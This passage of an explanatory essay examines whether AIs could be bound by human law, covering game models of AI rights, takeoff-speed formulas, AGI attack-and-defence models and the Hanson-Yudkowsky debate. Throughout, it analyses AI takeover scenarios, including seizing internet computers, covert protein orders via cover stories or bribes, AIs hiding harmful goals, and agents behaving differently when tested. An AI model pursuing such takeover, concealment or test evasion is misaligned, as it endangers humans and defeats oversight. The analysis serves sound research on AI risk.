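Threats of punishment do not help, because the AIs already expect humans to destroy them. A right not to be deleted helps only sometimes. It replaces the humans' option to attack with a milder exploitation, which gives the AIs 1,500 and humans 3,500 if the AIs obey. The AIs then prefer obeying to a war that gives them 1,000, and humans prefer exploitation to a peace that gives them 3,000. But if a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain exists. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AIs from attacking, which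 would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AIs. The AIs also have reason to doubt a promise that costs humans money every time they keep it.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI without property rights could not keep what it earned, and humans could threaten it into accepting any terms if it had no protection from harm. A treaty not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Small trades, however, can give both sides a reason not to attack. In the model, each side gains 3 from every trade and can keep trading, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

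The result depends on how much each side discounts later gains, meaning how much less it values them than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, even an endless series has a finite value. With gains of 3 a round, that value exceeds 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% a round. If a round lasts a day, this allows a discount of almost 20% a year, and trade can still be the better choice. If a round lasts a year, almost any discounting makes attack the better choice.

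Contract rights do not guarantee peace, even when both sides are patient. If each side expects the other to attack, both still do best by attacking. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting these rights would show AIs that humans intend to cooperate, and that repeated trade would then build trust.

Their model also requires a certain balance of power between humans and AIs. It excludes AIs that people can easily control and AIs that could reliably overpower humanity. It covers the wide range of "moderate" power around human level, where an attack might succeed but would carry real risks. In their example, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the original resources from war, so both gain from any peaceful division that gives them more. If the AIs' chance of winning rises to 90%, they can expect 72% from war and humans only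 8%. Peace can still benefit both sides, but humans may have to accept a very small share.

Trade also has to remain worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein (2024) acknowledge in their Lawfare essay *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* that the incentives fail once humans have no comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by spending time or resources on it, even if others do it better. An AI short of computer chips might hire people to look after its servers, to free its chips for work it valued more. An AI short of energy would have an incentive not to hire people, because they need energy too.

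With only two parties, human safety depends on what humans can still destroy and what they can still sell. Both may shrink as AI improves. Other AIs with property at stake could protect humans who had lost all their military and economic value, but the model doesn't include other AIs. They could also make contracts easier to enforce. The model assumes a working court, but if all the AIs are on one side, only humans are left to enforce the court's rulings.

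Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs some rights that people have, including the rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement, because AIs could use these rights to gain power quickly or secretly. The case for those limits is reasonable, but the limits would create the kind of legal line between humans and AIs that Grace wanted to avoid.

### When many copies count as one

Salib and Goldstein defend their use of a single AI player in a footnote. They write that if the first AGI runs as millions of copies that share identical goals and can coordinate, its actions are best described as those of one decision-maker. Carl Shulman made a related argument in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), a paper about software copies of human minds. He thought competition would favour groups of copies whose members were willing to let the group alter or delete them to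 serve its goals. Such a group would avoid many of the conflicts of interest that divide ordinary organisations.

If seven of the ten AIs with 9% of wealth each are copies of one model with a shared goal, together they hold 63%, more than the other three AIs and humans combined. They are then a dominant party, even though ownership records show ten AIs with equal shares. The seven may not even need to plot, because identical systems facing the same situation are likely to reach the same conclusion about when to break the law. An informer would then have no conversation to report.

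Copies of an AI do not always share an interest, however. Two people who both want to be rich are still rivals, since each wants the money for himself. Copies that each wanted wealth for themselves could likewise compete and inform on one another. But copies that all wanted the world to contain as many paperclips as possible would not care which of them owned the factory. For the alliance to hold, AIs must therefore be independent in what they want as well as legally separate. Ten companies that all rent the same model may supply fewer independent enforcers than three companies that each build their own.

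Even AIs with different goals could act as one party if they learned to coordinate well enough. Suppose that hundreds of AI agents from different companies could secretly agree on a joint plan. If they used this ability to enforce the law, they would make it stronger. But if they had a common interest in breaking the law, they would no longer find it hard to organise a plot, and Grace's argument relies on that difficulty.

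## Why does integration need AI power to grow gradually?

AI systems can enforce the law against another AI only if it is weaker than the rest of them combined. Gradual growth makes this more likely because projects that start a little late stay close behind the leader. It also gives courts, legislatures and the AIs themselves time to learn which rules work while someone can still enforce them.

### How a small lead becomes a large one

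Suppose the leading AI project is always a time *L* ahead of its nearest rival, and the capability of both doubles in every period *T*. Capability can be any quantity that doubles, such as the amount of engineering work that a project's AI systems finish in a week. At any moment the leader has doubled *L*/*T* more times than the rival, so:

Leader's advantage = 2^(*L*/*T*)

With a six-month lead, the leader is 1.2 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every two years, and 2.8 times if it doubles every four months. If it doubles every week, the leader is about 67 million times as capable.

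To apply this to law enforcement, we can use capability as a measure of power and assume that the leader's rivals are all equally capable and six months behind it. The leader is more powerful than all its rivals combined once the ratio of its capability to a single rival's exceeds the number of rivals.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage | Leader's share of power with two rivals | Leader's share of power with nine rivals |
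|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 | 37% | 12% |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 59% | 24% |
| 1 month | 64 | 97% | 88% |
| 1 week | 67 million | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At a doubling time of four months, nine rivals can restrain the leader but two cannot. Even nine are too few once the doubling time falls below about 1.9 months.

Capability is only a rough guide to power. A project that does 2.8 times as much engineering as its rival does not have 2.8 times as many factories or soldiers, and it needs time to turn its extra engineering into either. This difference between capability and power matters a great deal when the project does 2.8 times as much engineering as its rival, but probably very little when it does 67 million times as much.

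The formula assumes steady growth. If growth speeds up, the gap widens. Suppose the doubling time drops from four months to one month when a project reaches a certain level. The leader is 2.8 times ahead when it gets there. By the time the rival arrives six months later, the leader has doubled six more times and is 64 times ahead. Bostrom gave a similar example, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote in a draft paper on how many AI powers to expect. A project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A leader six months ahead reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover. If growth instead slows at a certain level, with the doubling time lengthening from four months to two years, the gap shrinks from 2.8 to 1.2 once both projects have passed that level.

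The formula also assumes that the lead stays the same length. A rival may move faster than the leader because it can use methods that others had to discover. If it doubles every three months and the leader every four, it catches up 18 months after it starts. Or the leader may pull away by using its AI for research and its income to buy more computers. If the rival doubles every five months and the leader every four, the leader's advantage grows from 2.8-fold to 6.5-fold in two years, and to about 23-fold in five.

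Finally, the formula leaves out copying. If rivals can reproduce whatever the leader does within four weeks, the effective lead is four weeks. With weekly doubling, this cuts the leader's advantage over each rival from 67 million times to 16 times. Copying therefore makes the biggest difference when growth is fast, but a 16-fold advantage is still enough to outweigh nine rivals combined.

### What lets rivals catch up?

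*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about such gaps in late 2008. In one, "Friendliness Factors", Hanson imagined several firms competing to make the next generation of a product such as a lawnmower or mobile phone. He listed 15 factors that influence how far the best firm will beat the others. The wider the likely spread, the more each firm should worry that this round will be its last.

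Some of Hanson's factors keep any one firm from getting far ahead of the others. Leaks let firms copy the best design, and shared standards make the leaked information easier to use. When firms buy inputs from one another, the winner's suppliers share in its gains. The firms may also all survive if each can adapt to a different niche.

Other factors widen the gap between the firms. One is cumulative advantage, where winning once makes it easier to win again. Another is lumpy design, where quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones, so a single good choice can put one firm far ahead. Hanson thought these gaps had narrowed over history. The ancestors of all present life seem to have eliminated every other form of life on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less unequal results. He attributed the narrowing mostly to information leaking more easily, which he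 considered a good sign for the future.

In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and suggested more. The most important was recursivity, his word for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work, as when an AI improves AI research. Yudkowsky thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains had taken over the world and Douglas Engelbart had not. Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, led a team in the 1960s that built computer tools partly to help it build better tools. The team never became extraordinarily productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He was not sure he understood recursivity, and he saw no reason why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human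 teams with tools.

Yudkowsky also distinguished between designs and hardware. Many projects can use a good design at the same time, but an AI that seizes poorly defended computers on the internet can keep other AIs off them. Such a seizure could be quick: Sotala and Yampolskiy report that a malicious program called Slammer infected more than 90% of the machines vulnerable to it within ten minutes.

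A legal system could influence several of his remaining suggestions. Competitors might make binding agreements to share what they win, or an outside authority might limit any one competitor's power. Hanson revised his list after reading the comments, and it now includes antitrust and firms that own large shares in each other. Yudkowsky noted that such limits depend on how well the authority monitors competitors and how quickly it can act. A three-year antitrust case might restrain a leader whose capability doubles every two years, but if the leader's capability doubled every month, it would double 36 times before the judgment.

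Hanson argued at greater length about trade in his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky", which he quoted during the debate. He thought that futurists often imagine self-sufficient small groups, like the tribes in which humans evolved. But in the modern economy, progress in each place depends on progress everywhere else. A small group could take over the world only if it could keep advancing some field of technology without outside help, and if those advances alone were enough to take over.

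Yudkowsky replied that sending data to a distant specialised processor costs very little, yet a typical computer does its hard calculations on its own chips, though he admitted that this proved nothing. He expected automation to increase gradually until, in some cases, no human operators were left. Hanson answered that automated production need not be local, since different groups could automate different steps and ship the results to each other. This seems right, since even the owner of a computer that does its own calculations could not have built it alone. An AI project that depends on outside suppliers has a reason to keep its contracts with them, and it can't easily grow much faster than they can deliver. Both restraints disappear if it learns to make its own hardware or can get far more out of the hardware it already has.

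### Smooth ground, steep ground and cliffs

In "Total Tech Wars", posted on 29 November 2008, Hanson argued that people can turn a race for any new technology into a war just by expecting a war. A group that thinks its rivals want total victory will refuse to share or trade with them, and the rivals will then have reason to do the same. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this could happen in only one of three possible technological landscapes.

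| Landscape | If projects keep their discoveries secret | If projects share their discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Steep | One project pulls ahead and dominates | Nobody dominates |
| With cliffs | One project can dominate | One project can still dominate |

When each advance in AI speeds up the next, a secretive project's lead grows like compound interest. If every project shares its advances, even the leading one accounts for only a small part of total progress. This is the case in which expectations matter, because projects that expect war will stop sharing and so bring about the dominance by one project that they fear.

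Where progress has cliffs, one project may take over the world with a single new discovery, even if all the projects had shared everything they knew until then. A project might also leave the sharing agreement and keep its own discoveries secret while still reading what the others publish. Progress may also be hard to share. Yudkowsky thought that progress in nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules, was probably steep, but that AI had cliffs.

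He had given an extreme example two days earlier, in which a state that already has advanced nanotechnology creates software copies of human researchers one day before anyone else. Within an hour, the copies might run at 100,000 times human speed, and an hour later at a million times. In the remaining 22 hours of the state's lead, they would do about 2,500 years of work. The state could publish its methods, but it would have to trust that none of its partners was hiding a way to run copies ten times faster.

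Hanson accepted that software copies of people could produce such a jump, depending on which needed technology came last. If brain scanning and modelling were ready long before computers became cheap enough, the copies would replace human workers gradually as computing costs fell. But if computers were already cheap when one group suddenly made the last breakthrough in modelling, that group could become enormously wealthy. Hanson still denied that Yudkowsky had shown AI to be special, and said that anyone who thought it far more winner-take-all than all earlier technologies needed "a damn good additional argument".

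Hanson's example suggests that a cliff is less likely if the last obstacle to powerful AI is a shortage of computers than if it is a missing idea. Many firms can buy more computers, and they can usually see when others are doing so, whereas an idea can come to one group without warning.

The landscape also determines what law can do. On smooth ground, ordinary property and contract law might be enough. On steep ground, legislators can prevent dominance by requiring projects to share discoveries or by breaking up the leader. Where there are cliffs, neither remedy is reliable, even if the takeoff as a whole is slow. Suppose a 20-year takeoff includes one discovery that multiplies capability by 100. A project that makes this discovery six months before its rivals is 100 times as capable as they are for those six months. Integration therefore needs both a long takeoff and growth without large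 jumps.

### When could one AI defeat the others?

An AI that is ahead can take over only if it acts before the others can protect themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with two AGIs that both seek power. The second begins its takeoff after a lag. Each AGI's takeoff lasts equally long and ends when the AGI is pursuing its own goals and can start to plan an attack or a defence. An attack permanently disables any AGI that has not yet completed its defence, and a completed defence always works. One power therefore results if:

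attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose a second AGI is 10 days behind the first and needs 5 days to prepare its defence. The first wins if it can attack within 15 days. Otherwise, both survive. Even with almost no lag, an attacker can win if attacking takes less time than preparing a defence.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to turn guesses about these times into probabilities. Someone who is fairly sure the lag will be months long, while attack and defence take only days, might put the chance of a single power at 92% or more. If the lag averages 15 units of time, attack 30 and defence 3, with modest uncertainty about each, the chance falls to about 0.3%. These figures are illustrations of the method, not forecasts.

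Defence may take longer than attack in computer security, at least at first. If an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker will get in. With enough resources, the defender can find and repair nearly all the flaws. Gradual growth in AI power gives defenders more time to make those repairs.

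Takeoff time does not appear in the condition, because it delays both AGIs equally. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that in this simple model it does not affect whether one power or several result. But they also say that more advanced AIs would need less time to attack and defend, so the speed of growth can still affect the outcome. Suppose an attack takes 300 days, a defence takes 100 and the lag is 180. Both AGIs survive, because the attack takes longer than the lag and defence combined, which is 280 days. If faster growth makes both AGIs ten times quicker at attack and defence while the lag stays the same, an attack takes 30 days and a defence 10. The first AGI then wins easily, because 30 is less than 190.

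The simple model also assumes that a completed defence holds against any attacker, however capable. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the shape of the takeoff would matter if the chance of success depended on relative capability. Such dependence seems more realistic, because a defence that works against an equal may not work against an AGI 64 times as capable.

An AGI may decide not to attack even if it could win. It may be unsure whether it is ahead, and a failed attack could bring retaliation or cut it off from trade. More rivals make attack less attractive, since the attacker must divide its resources to defeat them all. Each rival is also another possible attacker, so defence becomes more valuable.

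The model assumes that AGIs do not bargain, although integration is a kind of bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption by arguing that the weaker AGI has no reason to make concessions if the leader will still gain by attacking afterwards. If capability grows at least steadily, the leader's chance of winning will not fall with time, and any concession it extracts makes it stronger. They acknowledge that the leader might keep an agreement if it had much to gain from trade. The argument also looks weaker when many AGIs can punish a broken promise, because the leader then has to consider all of them.

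Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that several powers would be safer for humans than one. If each AGI has a 10% chance of sharing human values and siding with humans, a single winner probably won't, but about a tenth of a large population will. This assumes that the chances are largely independent. If all developers used the same faulty training method, perhaps none of the AGIs would share human values. Even if several AGIs survive, humans could die in a war between them.

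### Institutions need time to learn

Even if the leader never gets far ahead, a legal system needs time to adapt to its new members. Laws seldom work perfectly at first. A legislature writes a rule for the cases it can foresee, someone finds a case it missed, a court rules on that case, and the legislature amends the rule. With *L* set to the length of one such round, the lead-time formula gives how much AI capability grows in that time. If a round takes two years and capability doubles every four months, the amended rule will apply to AIs 64 times as capable as the ones that exposed the problem.

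Legislators also have a limited number of rounds of lawmaking. Suppose courts can enforce rules against AI systems when those systems first become important, but lose this power once the systems' capability has doubled ten times, to about 1,000 times its initial level. The figure of ten is invented, but the comparison between different speeds does not depend on it.

| Doubling time | Growth during one two-year round | Time until courts lose control | Complete rounds in that time |
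|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 20 years | 10 |
| 4 months | 64 times | 3 years and 4 months | 1 |
| 1 week | 2^104 times, if nothing stopped it sooner | 10 weeks | 0 |

If legislators can revise a law ten times, they can make some serious mistakes and still end up with one that works. If they can revise it only once, they have less room for error, and if they can't revise it at all, they have to get everything right in advance. Hanson hoped that shared law would avoid the need to perfect the values of machines before anyone builds them. In a fast takeoff, legislators would face a similar need to perfect the law.

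Sotala and Yampolskiy think a soft takeoff might also allow incremental machine ethics, in which engineers solve moral problems gradually and do not need a complete theory of human values first. Law has always developed incrementally, and people punished theft long before anyone had a theory of property.

Legislation also tends to start late. Rapid automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in the stock market. In their survey four years later, Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that people were still calling for regulation of high-frequency trading. They also doubted that rules for particular uses of AI would extend to basic research on AGI. A legislature that waited until AI systems were causing obvious harm would have fewer rounds left.

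Property also needs time because owners' sense of security comes partly from having seen thieves caught and debts paid. At first, AIs have little evidence about whether robbing humans would make the property system collapse. They can get some by watching how other AIs respond when one of them steals, but this evidence goes out of date as they become more capable. If an AI's capability doubles every four months, its two-year-old record of paying debts dates from when it had 1/64 of its present capability. That record is weak evidence of how it will behave now that it has much more to gain by defaulting.

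A good record can also mislead. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an AGI with harmful goals could pretend to behave well while society tries to teach it better ones, and that it might hide those goals far better than a human could. Slow growth does not remove this danger, because a patient AI can pretend for years. Even an honest record shows only how an AI behaves while others can punish it, so it is very weak evidence of how the AI would behave once they no longer could.

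### Could AI systems speed up the law?

Legal institutions may speed up, because AI systems could do much of their work. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes AI agents as subjects, users and makers of law. He gives the example of a company founder who uses AI agents instead of staff. One agent collects market data from websites, another searches patents for ideas, and a third writes forecasts for investors. These agents might break a website's terms, infringe a patent or mislead the investors. They are not legal persons, but in practice they either obey the law or violate it. They may also use the law, for example by making a contract to buy data and seeking a refund if the data never arrives.

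AI systems already help make law. Kolt reports that a city government in Brazil used AI to draft legislation in 2023, that the United Arab Emirates has indicated plans to do so nationally, and that some American federal judges use AI for research and drafting opinions. If AI judges and legislators could complete a round of correction in a day, growth would be much less of a problem. Even if capability doubled every week, it would increase by only about 10% per round, and 70 rounds would fit into the ten weeks before courts lost control.

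But Kolt points out that humans might not be able to keep up with such a legal system. New rules could arrive so fast that nobody knew what the law was on a given day. People might learn nothing from the opinions of AI judges whose reasoning no human understood. The rules might also require precautions that only an AI could take. Kolt argues that rules that adapted to each situation in real time would no longer be law, because they would lack the generality and publicity that separate law from arbitrary power. AI systems might manage very well under these rules, but human property would be much less secure, because people can't defend a right in court if they can't find out whether they have it.

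AI lawmakers would also have a conflict of interest. An AI that wrote the rules for cryptocurrency could make them lenient so that it and other AIs could trade more freely. Kolt expects most legal AI agents to run on a few underlying models, in which case legislators, judges and enforcers could all have the same flaw. Human institutions catch some errors because a judge may disagree with the legislature. Much of that protection would disappear if the same model did both jobs.

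Authorities could in principle enforce the law against an AI by confiscating its assets, banning it from certain activities, altering it or destroying it. Kolt doubts that developers would willingly build in such sanctions if they might lose business by doing so. The sanctions might be impossible to carry out against AIs more capable than humans, and nobody knows whether they would deter an AI whose motives differ from those of people and companies. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, whom Kolt quotes, imagined an AI given all the world's financial data and laws and told to make as much profit as it legally could. It might find loopholes too complicated for humans to notice, so legislators would never learn that the law needed correcting.

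For this reason, Kolt considers an alternative from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people in a healthy legal system follow its rules as standards for their own conduct, not just to avoid punishment. An AI with that attitude might respect the purpose of a law even when it found a loophole. Kolt regards it as an open question whether engineers can build such an AI. Instructions to obey the law sometimes improve the behaviour of present AI agents, but the agents often recognise when they are being tested and act differently. Slow growth would give researchers more time to solve this problem on systems that can't yet do much damage.

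Kolt warns that humans could lose power even if law and AI change each other gradually. Kolt compares AI systems to corporations, which gained legal recognition and then became powerful enough to shape the law, sometimes for antisocial ends. AIs with broad rights could do the same, and a bad rule would become harder to repeal as the AIs that benefited from it grew richer. Legislators in a slow takeoff would have more chances to reverse a loss of human power, but they would have to act before the AIs gained enough influence to stop them.

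## Why did advocates of a fast takeoff consider integration moot?

Yudkowsky expected a single AI to become so capable, so soon, that no court or rival could restrain it. He gave his reasons in a series of blog posts in late 2008, about ten months before Hanson published "Prefer Law to Values". He was therefore not answering that essay, but if he was right, its advice was of no use. Put in order, his argument runs as follows:

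1. An AI can rewrite the design of its own mind.
2. The gains feed further gains faster than rivals can react, and they stay with the AI that made them.
3. The leading AI therefore gets the option of taking control of the world.
4. An AI that is indifferent to humans will take that option, because control serves its goals far better than trade does.
5. What happens to humans then depends only on the AI's goals, whatever the law says.

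Hanson aimed most of his objections at the first three steps.

### Can an AI redesign its own mind?

In "Recursive Self-Improvement", posted on 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky described the layers of work behind a human achievement such as a bridge. Natural selection designed the brain, whose circuits do the thinking. People used their brains to develop science, science to learn how gravity works, and that knowledge to build the bridge. They have improved their methods and knowledge enormously but have never redesigned the circuits.

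Writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories is an ordinary programming task, unless the AI doing it runs on the old algorithm. Such an AI can install the new one and start its next task with a better memory. Yudkowsky called this recursion. He thought people underrated it because they can't watch their own neural circuits at work, and he suggested comparing humans with chimpanzees to see how much those circuits matter.

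Hanson had imagined a firm, UberTool, that found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It planned to spend millions on rounds of mutual improvement, keep the main results to itself, and emerge only when its costs were low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

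Hanson thought Engelbart's team had come closest to trying the plan. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But Hanson thought good tools needed thousands of small insights, which this head start could not replace, and he doubted that a trip through time to see modern tools would have helped Engelbart much. He then asked why anyone who rejected the UberTool story should believe the same story about a small team of AI minds.

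Engelbart's engineers got better tools but kept the same brains, so under Yudkowsky's distinction their failure is weak evidence about a mind that can change its own workings. Hanson's point about small insights still holds, because much of what makes a design good comes from seeing it fail in use, and an AI can't learn all of that by reading its own code.

Hanson also compared minds with cities. Nobody fears that a few planners will discover a grand theory of cities, build a city that everybody wants to live in, and use the profits to conquer the world. Cities work well because people have got many details right, and Hanson thought the same was true of minds. He cited Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, a program that Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so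 little. He then founded Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a database by hand. If Lenat was right, an AI would gain less from a new design than Yudkowsky thought, and more from knowledge that takes time to collect.

### Why would the gains come so quickly?

Recursion does not guarantee rapid growth, as two of Yudkowsky's own examples show. An optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can process its own code, but this speeds it up only once, by perhaps 50%. The program Eurisko improved some of its rules for finding better rules, made a few more changes and stalled.

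He explained the difference between stalling and taking off with the example of a bond. An owner who spends the interest receives the same amount every year, so total receipts *y* grow in a straight line. An owner who buys more bonds with the interest earns more each year, and the holding *y* grows exponentially:

Interest spent: *dy*/*dt* = *m*, so *y* = *m* × *t*

Interest reinvested: *dy*/*dt* = *m* × *y*, so *y* = e^(*m* × *t*), starting from 1

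Yudkowsky used such equations to show that past trends may be a poor guide once a process feeds on its own output. He did not think that anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving them. In *Hard Takeoff*, posted the next day, he argued that an AI with many such feedback loops would either stall or "go FOOM". Growth at a pace that suited humans would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and he compared this narrow range to a keyhole.

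A simple series shows the idea. Suppose that each round of improvement produces a gain *k* times as large as the one before.

| *k* | Total gain after 50 rounds, if the first gain is 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | about 10 |
| 1 | 50 |
| 1.1 | about 1,160 |
| 1.5 | about 1.3 billion |

Yudkowsky borrowed *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a chain reaction produces. He warned that a mass of plutonium can double its neutron output in a tenth of a second even if *k* is only 1.0006. That doubling takes about 1,155 generations of neutrons, but each generation lasts less than a ten-thousandth of a second. If a round of AI improvement took a day, the same *k* would give a doubling time of more than three years. A fast takeoff therefore needs short rounds as well as a *k* above 1. Rounds can be short if they consist of rewriting code,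 but not if they include building a chip factory.

One reader of *Hard Takeoff* similarly objected that *m* can take any value, so nothing in the equation separates fast growth from slow. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff after admitting that he could not predict a takeoff's course in numbers. Yudkowsky replied that an astronomer who doesn't know exactly where an asteroid will go can still estimate how small a region it must pass through to hit the Earth. He argued that most possible speeds are much too slow or much too fast for humans, so he expected AI to miss the range in between. His colleague Salamon (2011) also considered the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff comparatively small, "although non-negligible".

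Hanson attacked this reasoning in "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans". He imagined a firm that has examined many models of demand for its product. Nearly all predict either very slow growth, which would lose investors most of a million dollars, or very fast growth, which would make them billions. The firm concludes that it is a great investment even if fast growth has only a 0.1% chance. Hanson thought investors should be sceptical, because very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. He added that economies had long contained such loops. For example, a larger population produces more inventions, and cheaper transport lets industries serve larger regions more efficiently. Yudkowsky answered that forecasts of explosive growth sometimes come true, citing Microsoft's success.

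Hanson's argument is stronger here, because the share of conceivable equations that explode is weak evidence about whether AI will follow one of them. But Yudkowsky also had more specific reasons to expect a fast takeoff, and the hockey-stick objection does not rebut them.

One possible cause of a fast takeoff was a sudden gain in computing power. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that needs 50 years to make the improvements it has planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or finds profitable work and rents more machines. He guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make the AI only 10 times as fast, which would cut the planned work to 5 years. A government could still act within that time, so most of the acceleration would have to come from later improvements, each of which would also benefit from the extra machines.

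Nobody knew how much spare computing power an early AGI would find. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Moravec put the capacity of the human brain at about 10^14 operations a second, and Bostrom at about 10^17. The fastest supercomputer in November 2012 could do about 10^16 operations a second. It could have run a hundred human-level minds if Moravec was right, but only a tenth of one if Bostrom was right. This comparison is rough, because the two kinds of estimate count different operations.

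Yudkowsky also expected a jump once an AI understood AI theory as well as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite a standard textbook. It could then improve every part of its design. One reader thought this condition might give people years or decades of warning, since the AI would have to become very capable before the rapid phase began. Another replied that the AI could probably hide until it was ready to take control.

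Hanson found the timescale the hardest part to accept. In "Stuck In Throat", he understood Yudkowsky to be predicting that an AI could go from much less intelligent than humans to much more intelligent in under a week. Such growth, doubling perhaps every hour, was far outside all earlier trends. That speed also made the scenario dangerous, because a week is much shorter than both the usual lead of one team over another and the time others need to react. He also wondered whether the AI's creators could slow its growth near human level and examine its goals.

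In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted with their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky identified the central issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability an AI gains by using its present ability to build better minds. In 2008 he had inferred from the human brain, which is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, that natural selection had not met sharply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. Hanson had called this far from sufficient. The 2013 report proposed that each side write out its assumed returns as formal curves so that historical evidence could rule some of them out, but the claim about speed still rested largely on judgement at that point.

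### Why would the gains stay in one place?

Very fast growth might not produce a single dominant AI if improvements spread from one AI to another. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" (3 December 2008), Yudkowsky explained why he expected that they would not spread. He observed that AI developers could obtain raw data, such as collections of chess games, but did not buy ready-made concepts and plug them into their programs, so each program had to learn for itself. Two AIs that saw the same apple would form separate concepts of it and would need a specially designed language to exchange what they had learned. The exchange would be even harder if their architectures differed.

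He thought the same barrier applied to improvements in an AI's code, because an AI can change its own code much more easily than it can adapt that change to a mind built on other principles. AIs that could understand and install one another's improvements would already be able to do AI theory. He argued that one of them should have begun its takeoff by then, so a market in improvements would develop too late.

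But a rival doesn't have to translate the leader's improvements if it can copy the whole program. Bostrom thought that a rival who closely monitored the leader might still need months to change its approach. In the discussion Grace opened on chapter 5 of his *Superintelligence*, a reader asked why a rival with access to the code wouldn't simply run it. Filan suggested that the rival might need time to conclude that its own technology would not win, and that the code might suit only the leader's computers. Neither seems likely to delay a determined rival for years. If rounds of improvement last hours, however, a delay of a few weeks could be enough to secure a lasting lead, so the argument for such a lead depends on the argument that takeoff would be fast.

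Yudkowsky did not believe that humans would be saved even if many AIs traded improvements and the whole economy took off together. He compared humans in that scenario to a country where nobody can invest and which cannot adopt any new technology. He also argued that comparative advantage would not guarantee humans work. Employers have to train workers, supervise them and check the results, and a fast AI would not spend what felt like a year explaining a problem to a human who would probably get it wrong.

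This is a serious objection to any plan in which humans live on wages, but a much weaker one to Hanson's plan for the later era, in which they live on property. To show that property law is also moot, Yudkowsky needs an AI that nobody can stop from seizing what humans own.

### When does a lead become control?

Yudkowsky pictured an AI that designs proteins, orders them over the internet from a laboratory that delivers within 72 hours, and uses them to build molecular machinery. Hanson replied that an AI that depended on distant suppliers would struggle to build an industry this way without being noticed. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently clever AI could invent a cover story or pay a bribe, and that an order for a few proteins would alarm no one. Hanson responded that this assumed a machine so intelligent that, when it was a week old and had done nothing visible except order proteins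 by mail, it would know how to build a small industry more powerful than the rest of the world's industry combined.

Such an AI would need almost no trial and error or help that others could withhold. This is possible only if the earlier steps of the argument hold in an extreme form. An AI that was only several times better than its rivals would still depend on its suppliers.

Chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* makes the case more generally. According to Grace's summary, leading projects in Bostrom's historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of their closest followers, and a fast takeoff could turn such a lead into a decisive strategic advantage. Like Hanson, Bostrom considered how quickly ideas spread and whether governments restrain the leader.

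A project strong enough to win might also be small, because a few people could add the missing ideas if others had already published most of them. Bostrom expected governments to take an interest in the largest projects and perhaps take them over. But governments could not integrate an AI into the legal system if they didn't know about it. They might not find a small project that was designed to be secret from the start, or might not look for one because firms and academics didn't want their research called dangerous.

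Christiano disagreed in a guest note to Grace's summary. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says he later took over from Hanson as the leading defender of gradual takeoff. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. At 1,000 times, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Inventors usually sell or lease a new technology because it is worth more when more people use it. Christiano thought a state was much more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets than such a firm was to steal the world's resources without serious consequences.

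One reader replied that an AI would not have to outproduce everyone. It might be enough to control the main armies or to steal faster than the world economy grew. Others discussed the few hundred Spaniards who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with the help of local rebels. Kokotajlo thought this help made the precedent more relevant, because an AI could also find human allies. It might advise one side in a world war and end up in charge. If so, Christiano's figure overstates how productive a project must be to win. The AI would instead need exceptional skill at persuasion and strategy, and would have to avoid being discovered by people with strong reasons to stop it.

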